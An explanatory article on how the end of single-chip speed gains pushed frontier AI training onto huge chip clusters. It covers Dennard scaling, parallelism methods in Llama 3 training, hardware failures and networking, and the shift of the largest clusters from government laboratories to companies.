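# How the end of single-chip scaling changed who can build frontier AI

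## Why computing power now comes from many chips instead of faster ones

Frontier AI models are the most capable AI systems of their day. Developers train them by running a very long calculation that adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until it predicts its training data well. Training compute, the usual measure of such a run, is the total number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in FLOP. One FLOP is one operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on floating-point numbers (the computer's version of scientific notation). FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second.

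No single processor can finish a frontier training run in a useful time, so developers use clusters of many AI chips, connected by a fast network so that they can work on one job. An AI chip is a processor built for the parallel arithmetic of neural networks, such as an Nvidia GPU, a Google TPU or a Huawei Ascend. The leading clusters hold tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips, and few organizations can buy, power and connect that many. This limit on who can build frontier AI comes partly from semiconductor physics. Since the mid-2000s, engineers have been unable to make each processor much faster, so most extra computing power has come from running more processors at once.

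### Moore's law and Dennard scaling

Moore's law concerns only the number of components on a chip, though people often use the term for the whole history of computers getting faster. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed in 1965 that this number was doubling at a regular pace, which settled at about two years. His observation doesn't imply that chips will get faster, or that they won't overheat as transistors are packed closer together.

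A second regularity, Dennard scaling, took care of the heat. In a paper from IBM, Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, worked out what happens to a transistor when a designer shrinks all of its dimensions and its voltage together. The argument needs one formula. A transistor is a switch, and each time it switches it charges and discharges a small capacitance, an electrical store whose energy ends up as heat. For a circuit that goes through this once per clock cycle, the power is

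P = CV²f

where C is the capacitance, V the supply voltage and f the clock frequency. Now shrink every dimension by a factor k. Capacitance falls by k, because the area of each component falls by k² while the insulating gap also narrows by k. Lower the voltage by k as well, which keeps the electric field inside the transistor as it was. The smaller switch charges faster, so the clock can speed up by k. The new power is

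P′ = (C/k) × (V/k)² × (kf) = CV²f / k²

Each transistor draws k² times less power and covers k² times less area, so power per unit of area stays constant. A manufacturer could therefore put many more circuits on a chip and, as Dennard and colleagues wrote, "the cooling problem is essentially unchanged".

They tested the rule with k = 5, shrinking the transistor's current-carrying channel from 5 micrometers to 1. When they divided the small transistor's voltage and current scales by five, its measured curves nearly coincided with those of the large one. They thought the exact match in current was partly luck.

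The industry moved in smaller steps. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Design Shifts As Fundamental Laws Run Out Of Steam*, Roddy Urquhart of the processor company Codasip recalls that each generation doubled the number of transistors and raised the clock rate by about 40%. This matches the rule with k = 1.4, since 1.4² is about 2. The table shows one such generation, first as Dennard described it and then with a voltage that no longer falls.

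| Change in one generation (k = 1.4) | Voltage falls by k | Voltage fixed, clock rises by k | Voltage and clock both fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit of area | ×2 | ×2 | ×2 |
| Clock frequency | ×1.4 | ×1.4 | ×1 |
| Power per transistor | ×0.5 | ×1 | ×0.7 |
| Power per unit of area | ×1 | ×2 | ×1.4 |

With the voltage fixed, a designer who keeps raising the clock speed gets twice as much heat from the same area after one generation and about eight times as much after three. Even at a constant clock speed, heat still rises by 40% per generation if every transistor is active. The National Research Council (2011) concluded that designers could therefore power up only a shrinking share of a chip's area at once. Engineers call the unpowered part "dark silicon".

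Estimates for recent manufacturing processes also show transistors shrinking faster than their power use falls. The industry labels processes in nanometers, with smaller numbers for newer processes. According to figures compiled in *Defying Moore*, an article on the economics of AI chips, moving from 12 to 3 nanometers reduces a transistor's area to 14% of its former value but its power only to 43%, so power per unit of area roughly triples.

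The voltage stopped falling largely because transistors leak current, a problem the 1974 paper had already described. A transistor turns on when the voltage at its gate passes a threshold, and if the supply voltage comes down, the threshold has to come down with it. But a transistor below its threshold still leaks a small current, which shrinks exponentially as the gate voltage drops further below the threshold. The steepness of that exponential depends on temperature and doesn't improve as the transistor gets smaller, so every equal cut in the threshold multiplies the leakage by the same factor. Dennard and colleagues considered running the chip colder, found that this would upset the other scaling relations, and concluded that designers would have to accept the leakage. At the time it mattered mainly for memory circuits. Three decades of shrinking made it a problem for processors too, and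 Urquhart dates the end of the rule to 2005.

Transistor counts kept rising after Dennard scaling ended around 2005, but designers had to make other compromises, above all giving up on faster clocks. Some writers therefore overstate how closely Moore's law depended on Dennard scaling. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that Moore's law could not have run for decades without Dennard scaling because chips would eventually have melted. That seems right for the years before 2005.

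### The turn to several cores

Sources date the break slightly differently, depending on what they measure. In *The Free Lunch Is Over*, the programmer Herb Sutter (2004) showed that transistor counts on Intel's chips kept climbing while clock speeds flattened sharply around the beginning of 2003. Intel had reached 2 GHz (two billion clock cycles per second) in August 2001. On the earlier trend, it would have sold a 10 GHz chip by early 2005, but by then it had reached only 3.4 GHz. *The Revolution Inside the Box* tracks a standard set of processor benchmarks from 1982 to 2007 and finds that exponential gains for programs running as a single sequence of instructions had ended by June 2004.

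The industry's forecasters did not foresee the slowdown in processor speeds. According to Berkeley Lab, their roadmap had been remarkably accurate until 2005, when it still predicted clock rates of over 12 GHz. By 2006, a single processor core was nearly three times slower than the previous decade's trend implied.

In May 2004, eWeek reported that Intel was canceling its next desktop chip, code-named Tejas, and a related server chip, and bringing forward dual-core chips, which put two complete processors on one piece of silicon. R&D World's *Intel Scraps Tejas, Will Focus On Dual-Core Processors* linked the decision to trouble making high-frequency chips on Intel's new 90-nanometer process and to those chips' power consumption. But Intel's spokesman said that engineering difficulties had nothing to do with it and that dual-core chips made more business sense, according to IT World Canada.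 The two explanations overlap, since heat was a large part of why faster single-core chips made less business sense. Later that year, Intel also abandoned its plans for a 4 GHz chip.

By September, Intel's president, Otellini, had committed all of the company's future designs to multicore and promised dual-core products for desktops, laptops and servers in 2005 (*Keynote Transcript*, 2004). He also declared Moore's law "alive and well", which was true in the narrow sense that Intel still doubled transistor density every two years, but the extra transistors now went into more cores.

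Using several slower cores was attractive because a core's power use is roughly proportional to its clock speed times the square of its voltage. A core with a 20% slower clock can usually run at a lower voltage, and if the voltage also falls by 20%, power falls to 0.8² × 0.8, or about half. Two such cores draw about as much power as the original one and can do 1.6 times the work.

Two processors finish a job faster than one only if the work can be split between them. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, published an influential report on parallel computing in 2006. *Confronting Parallelism*, HPCwire's 2007 interview with two of them, quotes their colleague Kurt Keutzer, who called the move to parallelism "a retreat from even greater challenges" in building a fast single core that doesn't overheat.

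The shift to multiple cores was mostly bad news for programmers. Until then, existing software had run faster on each new chip without anyone rewriting it, which Sutter called the "free lunch." Two 3 GHz cores don't match a 6 GHz processor, because the cores spend time coordinating and a program written as one sequence of steps can use only one of them. By Amdahl's law, if a tenth of a program has to run in sequence, 100 processors speed it up by 1 / (0.1 + 0.9/100), or about nine times, and no number of processors can speed it up more than ten times. Most software in 2004 was limited in this way, but people whose problems had almost no sequential part could gain much more from adding processors.

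### Why neural networks suited parallel chips

Training a neural network suits parallel computing because most of the work is matrix multiplication, which combines two tables of numbers into a third. Each entry in the result is a sum of products, and no entry depends on any other. Multiplying two tables of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns takes about 137 billion operations and gives nearly 17 million entries, which different circuits can calculate at the same time. The calculation also reuses each input number thousands of times, which reduces the need to fetch numbers from main memory. Sutter estimated that such a fetch takes 10 to 50 times as long as using the small store on the chip itself.

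Chips suited to this kind of work already existed for computer graphics. A graphics processing unit (GPU) runs the same short calculation for millions of pixels, so its designers filled it with simple arithmetic units and left out much of the circuitry that an ordinary processor uses to speed up a single sequence of instructions. In 2006 Nvidia introduced CUDA, software that let programmers use its GPUs for general calculation. In *Government, University, & Industry Cooperation*, Nvidia's chief scientist, Dally (2025), traces CUDA to publicly funded university research on parallel computers, and lists a 2010 project with the AI researcher Andrew Ng as the start of Nvidia's software library for neural networks.

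*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) made the combination of neural networks and graphics cards famous. The researchers trained a network with 60 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to sort 1.3 million photographs into 1,000 categories. The network, which became known as AlexNet, beat the previous best error rates by a wide margin. Training took five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 graphics cards, which people bought for computer games. The network was too big for one card's memory, so the researchers put half of the neurons on each card and let the two halves exchange data only at certain layers.

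### What still improves on a single chip

None of this means that chips have stopped getting better. Dally (2024), in *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, shows the peak speed of Nvidia's chips at inference (running a trained model, as opposed to training it) rising about 5,000-fold in twelve years. Very little of that came from the old source. Dally's breakdown has five factors, which multiply to roughly the total:

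- Shorter numbers gave about 32×. The chips of 2012 used 32 bits for each number and the newest can use 4, and circuits for short numbers are far smaller.
- More complex instructions gave 12.5×. Fetching and preparing an instruction costs about 30 picojoules of energy, against 1.5 for the single multiply-and-add that it might order. One instruction that sets off a whole block of matrix arithmetic cuts this overhead from twenty times the useful work to about a fifth of it.
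- Better manufacturing processes gave 3×.
- Skipping some of the zeros in a network gave 2×.
- More silicon area gave the last 2×.

The headline number somewhat overstates the hardware's improvement because it compares 32-bit arithmetic at the start with 4-bit arithmetic at the end, and training generally needs more precision than inference does. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) provides a better guide for training. It covers chips from the mid-2000s to 2025 and finds that speed on ordinary 16-bit arithmetic doubled every 1.43 years, which is a factor of about 340 over twelve years. The size and bandwidth of the memory attached to the chips doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years, or about twelvefold in the same time, so the arithmetic units have become harder to keep busy.

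*Defying Moore* estimates how much slow memory limits the speedup from a newer manufacturing process. It assumes a language model that spends 64% of its running time on arithmetic, 26% on moving data to and from memory, and 10% waiting on small operations. Going from a 12-nanometer to a 3-nanometer process could make the arithmetic 14.5 times faster, but it wouldn't increase memory bandwidth. Moving data would take as long as before, and the whole job would run at most 2.9 times faster, compared with the factor of eight traditionally expected from three generations. The low estimate supports the paper's proposal for its own specialized chip on the older process, and it leaves out the faster memory that manufacturers add to new chips. The paper's predicted speedups were fairly close to those measured between two generations of Nvidia chips, though mostly too high.

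Chip size is also limited. The machine that projects circuit patterns onto silicon can expose only a little over 800 square millimeters at once, and the largest AI chips already fill that area. Nvidia's B200 gets around the limit by joining two maximum-size dies (single pieces of silicon) so closely that software treats them as one chip. Dally's slides present a rack of 72 such GPUs, all connected to one another, as the "new unit of compute".

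### How many chips a large run needs

Four quantities determine how much training compute a developer gets out of its hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilization × time

Utilization is the share of peak speed that a run achieves. It is always well below 100% because chips wait for memory and for one another.

In an earlier set of slides, Dally gives Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, a peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, at 700 watts. If utilization is 40%, one chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a round figure that also appears in laws on frontier AI, would then take it 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds, or roughly 7,900 years. To finish in 100 days, a developer would need about 29,000 chips, which together would draw about 20 megawatts, before counting cooling, networking and everything else in the building. At 30% utilization,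 the developer would need nearly 39,000 chips.

The H100 is no longer Nvidia's fastest chip, but analysts commonly use it to measure computing capacity. One H100-equivalent is the peak speed of one H100, and this unit lets them add up the capacity of fleets with different chips. By Nvidia's figures for 8-bit arithmetic, a B200 is about two and a half H100-equivalents.

A developer with fewer chips could train for longer. A run of three years instead of 100 days would need only about 2,600 chips. But if chip speed doubles every 1.43 years, the chips on sale at the end of that run would be more than four times as fast as the ones used for it, and competitors would have trained several newer models by then.

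Waiting for one chip to become fast enough is worse. It would have to be 29,000 times as fast as an H100, which would take about 21 years at the same doubling time, and developers' demands have grown much faster than that. Dally's chart shows the compute behind leading models rising ten-million-fold in the twelve years to 2024. If chips for 16-bit arithmetic became about 340 times faster over the same period, developers had to find the remaining factor of around 30,000 elsewhere. They used longer runs, better utilization, lower precision and, above all, larger clusters, which grew from AlexNet's two graphics cards to tens of thousands of chips.

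## How one training run is divided among thousands of chips

A training run is a single calculation, so a developer with tens of thousands of chips has to divide it into pieces and keep the pieces synchronized. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes in unusual detail how Meta did this to train Llama 3 405B, a language model with 405 billion parameters, on 16,384 H100 chips. The run used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is no longer large, but developers still use the same methods.

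### One training step

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its training repeats one step about a million times. In the forward pass, the chips run a batch of text through the model's layers in order and predict every next token. The loss measures how far these predictions are from the real text. In the backward pass, the chips go through the layers in reverse and calculate the gradient, which is how much the loss would change if each parameter were changed slightly on its own. Different chips work on different parts of the batch, so they then exchange their gradients and add them up. In the update, a rule called the optimizer moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The next step uses the new parameters, so it can't start until the update is finished.

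Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, count six operations per parameter for each token, with one multiplication and one addition in the forward pass and twice as many operations in the backward pass. For most of the Llama 3 run, a batch held about 16 million tokens, so a step for the 405-billion-parameter model took 6 × 405 billion × 16 million, or roughly 4 × 10¹⁹ operations. Each chip performed about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, around 40% of its peak, and together the chips finished a step in about six seconds.

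No developer could train this model on one chip, however long the run, because it wouldn't fit in the chip's memory. During training, each parameter typically takes about 16 bytes: two for the parameter, two for its gradient and twelve for the optimizer, which keeps a more precise copy of the parameter and two running averages of past gradients. For 405 billion parameters, that is about 6.5 TB. An H100 has 80 GB of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside an AI chip, so holding this data takes more than 80 chips. The chips also need room for the intermediate results of the forward pass, which the backward pass reuses.

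### Four ways to split the work

Large runs combine several methods of dividing a training step among chips. The methods differ mostly in how much data the chips have to exchange, and how often.

| Method | What it splits | What the chips send | How often | Link it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | The batch of text | Gradients for the whole model | Once per step | Cluster network, even between nearby buildings |
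| Tensor parallelism | The matrices inside each layer | Partial results to add up | Several times per layer | The fastest links, inside a server or rack |
| Pipeline parallelism | The stack of layers | The output of one group of layers | At each boundary between groups | Cluster network |
| Expert parallelism | The "experts" inside a layer | Each token's data, to its experts and back | At each layer with experts | Fast links, inside a rack where possible |

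Data parallelism is the simplest method. Several groups of chips each hold a copy of the model, work on different text and communicate only to combine their gradients. They can do much of this combining while the backward pass is still running, since the gradients of the last layers are ready first. Meta used a variant called fully sharded data parallelism, in which the groups divide the optimizer's data among themselves instead of each keeping all of it. This saves memory but adds some communication between groups.

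In tensor parallelism, several chips work on the same layer for the same text, each with its own block of the layer's matrices. Each chip computes only part of every sum, so the chips must add their parts together before the calculation can continue. In Llama 3 405B, the data for one sequence of 8,192 tokens comes to 268 MB at each layer. To add that up across eight chips, each chip has to receive about 470 MB, twice per layer in the forward pass alone. Over a 400 Gbit/s network link, the two exchanges would take 19 milliseconds, longer than the layer's arithmetic, which takes about 16. Meta therefore kept tensor parallelism inside the server, where eight chips share Nvidia's much faster NVLink connections.

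Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips a few of the model's layers. A group passes its output to the next one only once per piece of text, so the traffic is light. The problem is waiting: while the first group works on the first layers, the others have nothing to do. Developers cut the batch into micro-batches and feed them in one after another, as on an assembly line. With p groups and m micro-batches, the idle share of the time, called the bubble, is

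(p − 1) / (p − 1 + m)

For 16 groups and 16 micro-batches, the formula gives an idle share of 15/31, or 48%. A common way to reduce this is to give each group several separate slices of the model instead of one block, so that each micro-batch passes through the group several times. With eight slices per group, the formula gives about 10%.

Expert parallelism applies only to mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many alternative sub-networks (the experts) and a small router that picks a few of them for each token. Llama 3 405B isn't one of these, but many newer models are. Lockwood's *MAI-1* reports that Microsoft's MAI-Base-1 has a trillion parameters but uses only 35 billion for any one token, with 8 of 512 experts active. Different chips hold different experts, so each token's data has to travel to the chips that hold the experts picked for it. If the router favors a few experts,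 their chips become a bottleneck.

Meta used eight-way tensor parallelism, 16 pipeline groups and 128 data-parallel copies, for a total of 16,384 chips (8 × 16 × 128). Each copy of the model occupied 128 chips in 16 servers. For very long documents, Meta added context parallelism, which splits a single text across chips. The more a method communicates, the shorter the network links Meta assigned to it. Meta applied the same rule in its later network for more than 100,000 chips. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) reports that the delay between two chips is 7 times as long across racks as within one, 15 times across zones of a building and 30 times between buildings.

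Even data parallelism, the method that communicates least often, needs a network much faster than an ordinary internet connection. Meta exchanged gradients as 32-bit numbers, four bytes each, so one full set for 405 billion parameters is about 1.6 TB. Sending it takes 36 hours on a 100 Mbit/s line and about half a minute on one 400 Gbit/s link, which is still five times as long as the training step. But the 128 chips that together hold a copy of the model each have their own 400 Gbit/s link and send only their own share of the gradients, which cuts the time to about a quarter of a second. Distributing the results takes at most another quarter of a second. Sending the gradients for a million steps over the 100 Mbit/s line would take about 4,000 years, so training across distant sites requires a method that exchanges much less data.

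### Why more chips bring less and less

Amdahl's law applies to training too, because the layers within a step have to run in order, and so do the steps. A developer can take fewer steps by using larger batches, but only up to a point.

A larger batch gives a more accurate estimate of the gradient, much as a larger sample makes a poll more accurate. While the batch is small, doubling it halves the number of steps, as *Power Lines* (2025) explains, so twice as many chips can finish in half the time. Past the critical batch size, the estimate is already good and more text improves it little. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph quote an approximate formula from 2018 for the improvement in the loss from one step:

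ΔL = ΔL_max / (1 + b_noise / b)

Here b is the batch size, ΔL_max is the improvement per step from an unlimited batch, and b_noise measures how noisy the gradient is. When b equals b_noise, a step achieves half of ΔL_max. A batch ten times as large achieves 91%, so ten times the computation yields only 1.8 times the improvement.

The critical batch size grows as the model improves. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured it during training in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*. By starting with a small batch and enlarging it, they trained a one-billion-parameter model with 43% fewer steps and a slightly better loss. Meta had also raised Llama 3's batch in stages, from 4 million tokens to 16 million. Across different runs, the critical size depends mainly on the amount of training text, according to research that *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) summarizes. In one fit that *Power Lines*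 quotes, it rises with the number of tokens to the power 0.47, so ten times as much text allows a batch only about three times as large. That fit comes from a model with 302 million parameters and may not hold exactly for models a thousand times bigger.

Once the batch can't grow any more, adding chips leaves each one with less to do. When Meta went from 8,192 to 16,384 chips with the same 16-million-token batch, each copy's share fell from 32 sequences to 16, and utilization slipped from 43% to 41%. That loss was small, but spreading the batch's 2,048 sequences over 2,048 copies, on 262,144 chips, would have left each copy with one sequence and 15 of its 16 pipeline groups idle at any moment. Meta's *Scaling Llama 3 Training with Efficient Parallelism Strategies* (Chu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a real constraint even at 16,384 chips. There were too few micro-batches to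 fill the pipeline, and a shorter pipeline would have required more tensor parallelism, with its constant stops.

A step also has a minimum duration, however many chips share it. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found that even a tiny matrix multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds on an Nvidia A100, the predecessor of the H100. They allow nine microseconds per multiplication to include network delays. Their simplified model needs four multiplications in sequence per layer, two forward and two backward, so a step through 100 layers takes at least 3.6 milliseconds. A Llama 3 step, at six seconds, takes more than a thousand times as long. But larger models need more text, so unless the batch grows as fast, they need more steps, and each step must be shorter for the run to end on time. They calculate that this "latency wall" limits a three-month run to about 10³¹ FLOP. Epoch AI, the research group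 where Erdil then worked, put the limit between 3 × 10³⁰ and 10³² FLOP.

In the same model, utilization starts to fall much earlier, above about 10²⁸ FLOP, because the chips can no longer move data fast enough. Adding chips still speeds up the run, until it reaches the latency wall. Within this range, utilization typically falls in inverse proportion to the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips, so doubling the cluster makes the run 1.6 to 1.7 times as fast.

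I would treat both thresholds as rough because they depend on the square of the batch size. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that the useful batch grows only with the sixth root of training compute, but they also cite a study that found growth closer to the cube root, which would allow much larger runs. Even their cautious figure of 10²⁸ FLOP is about 260 times the compute of Llama 3 405B.

### Failures

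Hardware failures already delay training runs of today's size. In ordinary synchronous training, every chip has to finish a step before any chip can start the next, so one failed chip stops the whole job. The operators then replace it and restart all the chips from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's state.

Meta counted 466 interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 405B. Of these, 47 were planned and 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours. Faulty GPUs caused 148, GPU memory 72, software bugs 54, and network switches and cables 35. Each chip was fairly reliable, with one interruption for every 5.8 years of operation, but the run used 16,384 of them. Automatic systems handled nearly all the failures, and staff had to intervene significantly only three times. Useful training took up more than 90% of the time. ByteDance later reached 97% over three months on 9,600 GPUs,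 according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026).

One slow chip can hold up thousands of others without any error message. A defective chip can also produce wrong numbers while appearing to work, which engineers call silent data corruption. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites Google's estimate that silent data corruption occurred every week or two during the training of its Gemini models.

The newest detailed account of training on about 100,000 chips, also from Meta, is *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026). It estimates that a cluster of this size has a failure every 18 minutes and needs 10 minutes to restart, which would leave only 8 minutes in every 18, or 44% of the time, for training. Connecting the chips takes about 200 seconds of each restart, compared with 17 seconds for 16,000 chips.

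One solution is to let a copy of the model drop out of training when one of its chips fails. The other copies continue with a smaller batch while the operators repair the broken copy. The repaired copy then fetches the current state from a healthy one while the others compute the next step. It contributes zeros to that step's gradients and is then back in sync with the others.

Meta tried this at full scale with 12 copies of 8,192 H100s each, in four buildings, and deliberately stopped one copy. The team calculates that useful time would rise from 44% to 80%, which is somewhat optimistic because it assumes that two later fixes work. In the test, the whole job stopped for about three minutes after the failure and for another 100 seconds when the copy rejoined, which would make useful time about 72%. The failure rate is also uncertain. Meta's job on 32,000 chips had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000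 servers per day, which would mean one about every 50 minutes at 100,000 chips. At that rate the old method would lose only a fifth of the time. The team could run only one short experiment at full size, so it checked the effect on model quality with 256 chips and found no lasting harm.

OpenAI and Microsoft have worked on the network instead. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues) describes a protocol that spreads each transfer over many paths and stops using a path within tens of microseconds if data goes missing. The design also splits each 800 Gbit/s connection into eight 100 Gbit/s connections, each to a separate parallel network. A switch can then serve 512 connections instead of 64, so two layers of switches can connect 131,072 chips, while three conventional layers would connect only 65,536. OpenAI has used the design for a training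 job on 75,000 chips.

OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026) reports that several links sometimes failed briefly within a minute, with no measurable effect on training. During one run for a frontier model, the operators rebooted four switches without coordinating with the teams whose jobs were running. With the earlier design, losing the link between a chip's network interface and its first switch would have ended the job.

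### Making many chips act as one

Tensor and expert parallelism are easier to use when more chips share the fastest links. Nvidia's NVL72 extends NVLink from the 8 chips of a server to the 72 chips of a rack. In the racks that *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes, each chip can send 900 GB per second to others in the rack, 18 times as much as over its 400 Gbit/s connection to other racks. The two exchanges that would take 19 milliseconds per layer on the slower link take about one millisecond within the rack. The rack's GB300 chips also have 288 GB of memory each, so one rack could hold the 6.5 TB of a 405-billion-parameter model three times over. Beam's main training run took 21.9 days on 6,144 of these chips.

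Huawei uses the same approach to make up for weaker chips. Its CloudMatrix system connects 384 Ascend 910C chips in 16 racks so that each can communicate directly with any other. The market research firm Forrester reports that the system needs 6,912 optical modules and uses 3.9 times as much power as Nvidia's GB200 system. A developer in China, where electricity is cheap and plentiful, may accept the higher power use. However, Forrester praises the system mostly for inference and says little about how well it would handle a long training run.

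The American company Cerebras goes furthest by leaving the silicon wafer in one piece. Chipmakers normally cut a wafer into separate chips, which data center builders then spend a great deal to reconnect. Cerebras's WSE-3, from 2024, has 900,000 small cores on about 46,000 square millimeters, more than fifty times the area of the largest ordinary chip, and data passing between cores never leaves the silicon. The wafer's memory is extremely fast but holds only 44 GB, so the parameters of a large model have to be stored in separate memory units and streamed through the wafer layer by layer. A frontier training run would still need many wafers and a network between them.

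### What a developer needs besides money

The network has to suit the way the developer splits the model, and the software has to suit both, so a developer can't get the same result by plugging the chips into an ordinary data center network. OpenAI spent two years on its protocol with AMD, Broadcom, Intel, Microsoft and Nvidia. Meta rewrote much of Nvidia's communication software and, as Si and colleagues report, made startup as much as 11 times faster for a job on 96,000 chips. Its engineers also built a tool that finds the faulty server behind a stalled job. In tests with about 1,500 deliberate failures, it identified the right server 97.8% of the time. With another tool, which imitates a 100,000-chip job on ordinary processors, they found a nine-second delay in the recovery software and cut it to 0.7 seconds before the real cluster was ready.

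This work takes rare experience more than a large staff. OpenAI wants very small teams to be able to run the networks of several supercomputers, but those teams have to recognize problems that few others have seen. For example, when the loss drifts from its expected course, the cause may be a software bug or rounding errors adding up across thousands of chips, and Chu and colleagues found the two especially hard to tell apart. New hardware makes such problems harder to recognize. Lockwood (2026), in *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all*, points out that developers have run their largest jobs on some of the first chips off the production line, with networking parts and protocols that were just as new.

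Smaller developers can now get part of this knowledge from others. OpenAI has released its protocol's specification, Meta has released the code of its communication software, and Nvidia sells the 72-chip rack as a standard product. A developer also may not need 100,000 chips. Microsoft trained MAI-Base-1 on 8,192 GB200s, or roughly 20,000 H100-equivalents, and the Beam run used even fewer chips. A capable team can rely largely on standard equipment and published methods at that size, but at 100,000 chips it needs people who have already run something close to that scale, experience they could have gained at only a very few companies.

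## How training clusters grew and passed from public laboratories to companies

In 2019 the largest known AI cluster belonged to the US government. Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, had 27,648 Nvidia V100 chips, and researchers from many fields shared it. By March 2025 the largest known cluster was Colossus in Memphis, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI). It had 200,000 chips and 57 times Summit's peak speed.

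### Five hundred systems

For *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz, Sanders and colleagues assembled the fullest public record of this growth, a dataset of about 500 systems that started up between 2019 and early 2025. They searched Google for phrases such as "GPU cluster" over successive 12-day windows, used a language model to extract names and chip counts from the results, and checked each candidate by hand. They also used company announcements, a list of notable AI models, and the Top500, a voluntary ranking of scientific supercomputers. A system qualified if it was on one campus and, when it started up, was at least 1% as fast as the world's leading AI system.

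The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's capacity of this kind, including about half of Meta's and none of Apple's. The growth rates depend less on full coverage, because they come from the 57 systems that ranked in the world's top ten when they started up. But the dataset is missing about half of the systems used for the 25 largest training runs.

The peak speed of the leading systems, in 16-bit arithmetic, grew 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months. Power grew 2.0-fold a year and hardware cost, adjusted for inflation, grew 1.9-fold. Pilz and colleagues attribute the growth in speed about equally to the number of chips and the speed of each chip, which both rose 1.6-fold a year.

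| | Summit, 2019 | Colossus, March 2025 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 27,648 | 200,000 | 7 |
| Peak speed (16-bit FLOP/s) | 3.5 × 10¹⁸ | 2.0 × 10²⁰ | 57 |
| Power | 13 MW | 300 MW | 23 |
| Hardware cost (2025 dollars) | $200 million | $7 billion | 35 |
| Power per chip | 470 W | 1,500 W | 3 |
| Hardware cost per chip | $7,200 | $35,000 | 5 |

Chips improved partly through technical progress and partly because developers paid more for each one and used more electricity to run it. Across all 57 systems, the trend was for cost per chip to rise by about 20% a year and power per chip by about 25%. The table exaggerates the rise in cost because governments often get discounts, and the estimates can be off by a factor of three.

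Measuring by dollars instead of chips therefore splits the growth differently. Spending rose 1.9-fold a year and speed per dollar only about 1.3-fold. On a logarithmic scale, which is needed because these factors multiply, spending accounts for about 70% of the growth in speed.

Training compute grew faster still, at 4–5× a year, partly because developers let their largest runs go on longer. The biggest company systems were about ten times as fast as the largest known training runs required. Their owners were buying capacity for experiments and other work as well as for the record-setting run.

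### From laboratories to companies

Companies owned less than 40% of the computing capacity in the dataset in 2019 and about 80% in 2025. The share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60% to 15%, and joint projects made up the rest. The true shift may be larger, because companies publish less about their machines.

Public laboratories kept building, but their leading systems became only 1.9 times as fast each year, compared with 2.7 times for companies. Epoch AI estimates that total capacity grew 1.8× a year in the public sector and 2.7× in the private sector. The largest known public system in early 2025, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had 22% of the speed of Colossus. El Capitan and the previous public leader, Frontier, each cost about $600 million, while Colossus cost $7 billion. Governments also tend to build a few research machines, while a large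 technology company may build dozens to serve millions of users.

University researchers can rent chips from cloud companies, but they may not be able to afford more than a few thousand, even for a short time. Pilz and colleagues cite a finding that academic institutions' share of large-scale machine learning models fell from about 65% in 2012 to 10% in 2023. Governments also lost some of their knowledge of the field. They know what their own laboratories run, but companies have little reason to publish the number and size of their clusters.

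The move to companies also changed which countries lead. In March 2025, the United States hosted about 75% of the capacity in the dataset and China about 15%. The United Kingdom, Germany and Japan, all once prominent in public supercomputing, had very little. The American share was already about 70% in 2019. China's appeared to reach 40% in early 2022 before falling, but the dataset includes so few systems that this peak may not be real. Many owners also rent out their clusters, so a cluster's location doesn't determine who uses it.

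### The largest sites in 2026

Growth has continued since that dataset ended. Epoch AI calculated in June 2026 that the record for computing capacity at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. The record rose from 80,000 H100-equivalents at a Google site in Nebraska to 760,000 at Meta's Prometheus. The record for power doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI's figures from September. Capacity grew faster than power because newer chips perform more computation per watt.

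The drop in doubling time from nine months to seven may not mean that growth accelerated. The newer trend line rests on ten record holders, and when Epoch AI varied their sizes and dates within the margins of error, annual growth ranged from 2.3× to 5.1×, which includes the earlier 2.5×. The two series also measure different things, since the newer one uses 8-bit speed and counts whole data centers, which may contain several clusters or serve several customers.

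The current record holder is Colossus 2, also in Memphis. Its predecessor was famous for how quickly it was built, taking 122 days from scratch according to OODA Loop's *xAI's Colossus 2*, which quotes the research firm SemiAnalysis. Colossus 2 is several times larger, and the company built it in stages, which Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) reconstructs from satellite images and a stock market filing. Workers started clearing land in February 2025, and the first 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips were running eight months later. The company had added 110,000 newer GB300s by April 2026 and at least 220,000 more by June. To get power quickly, it installed gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi.

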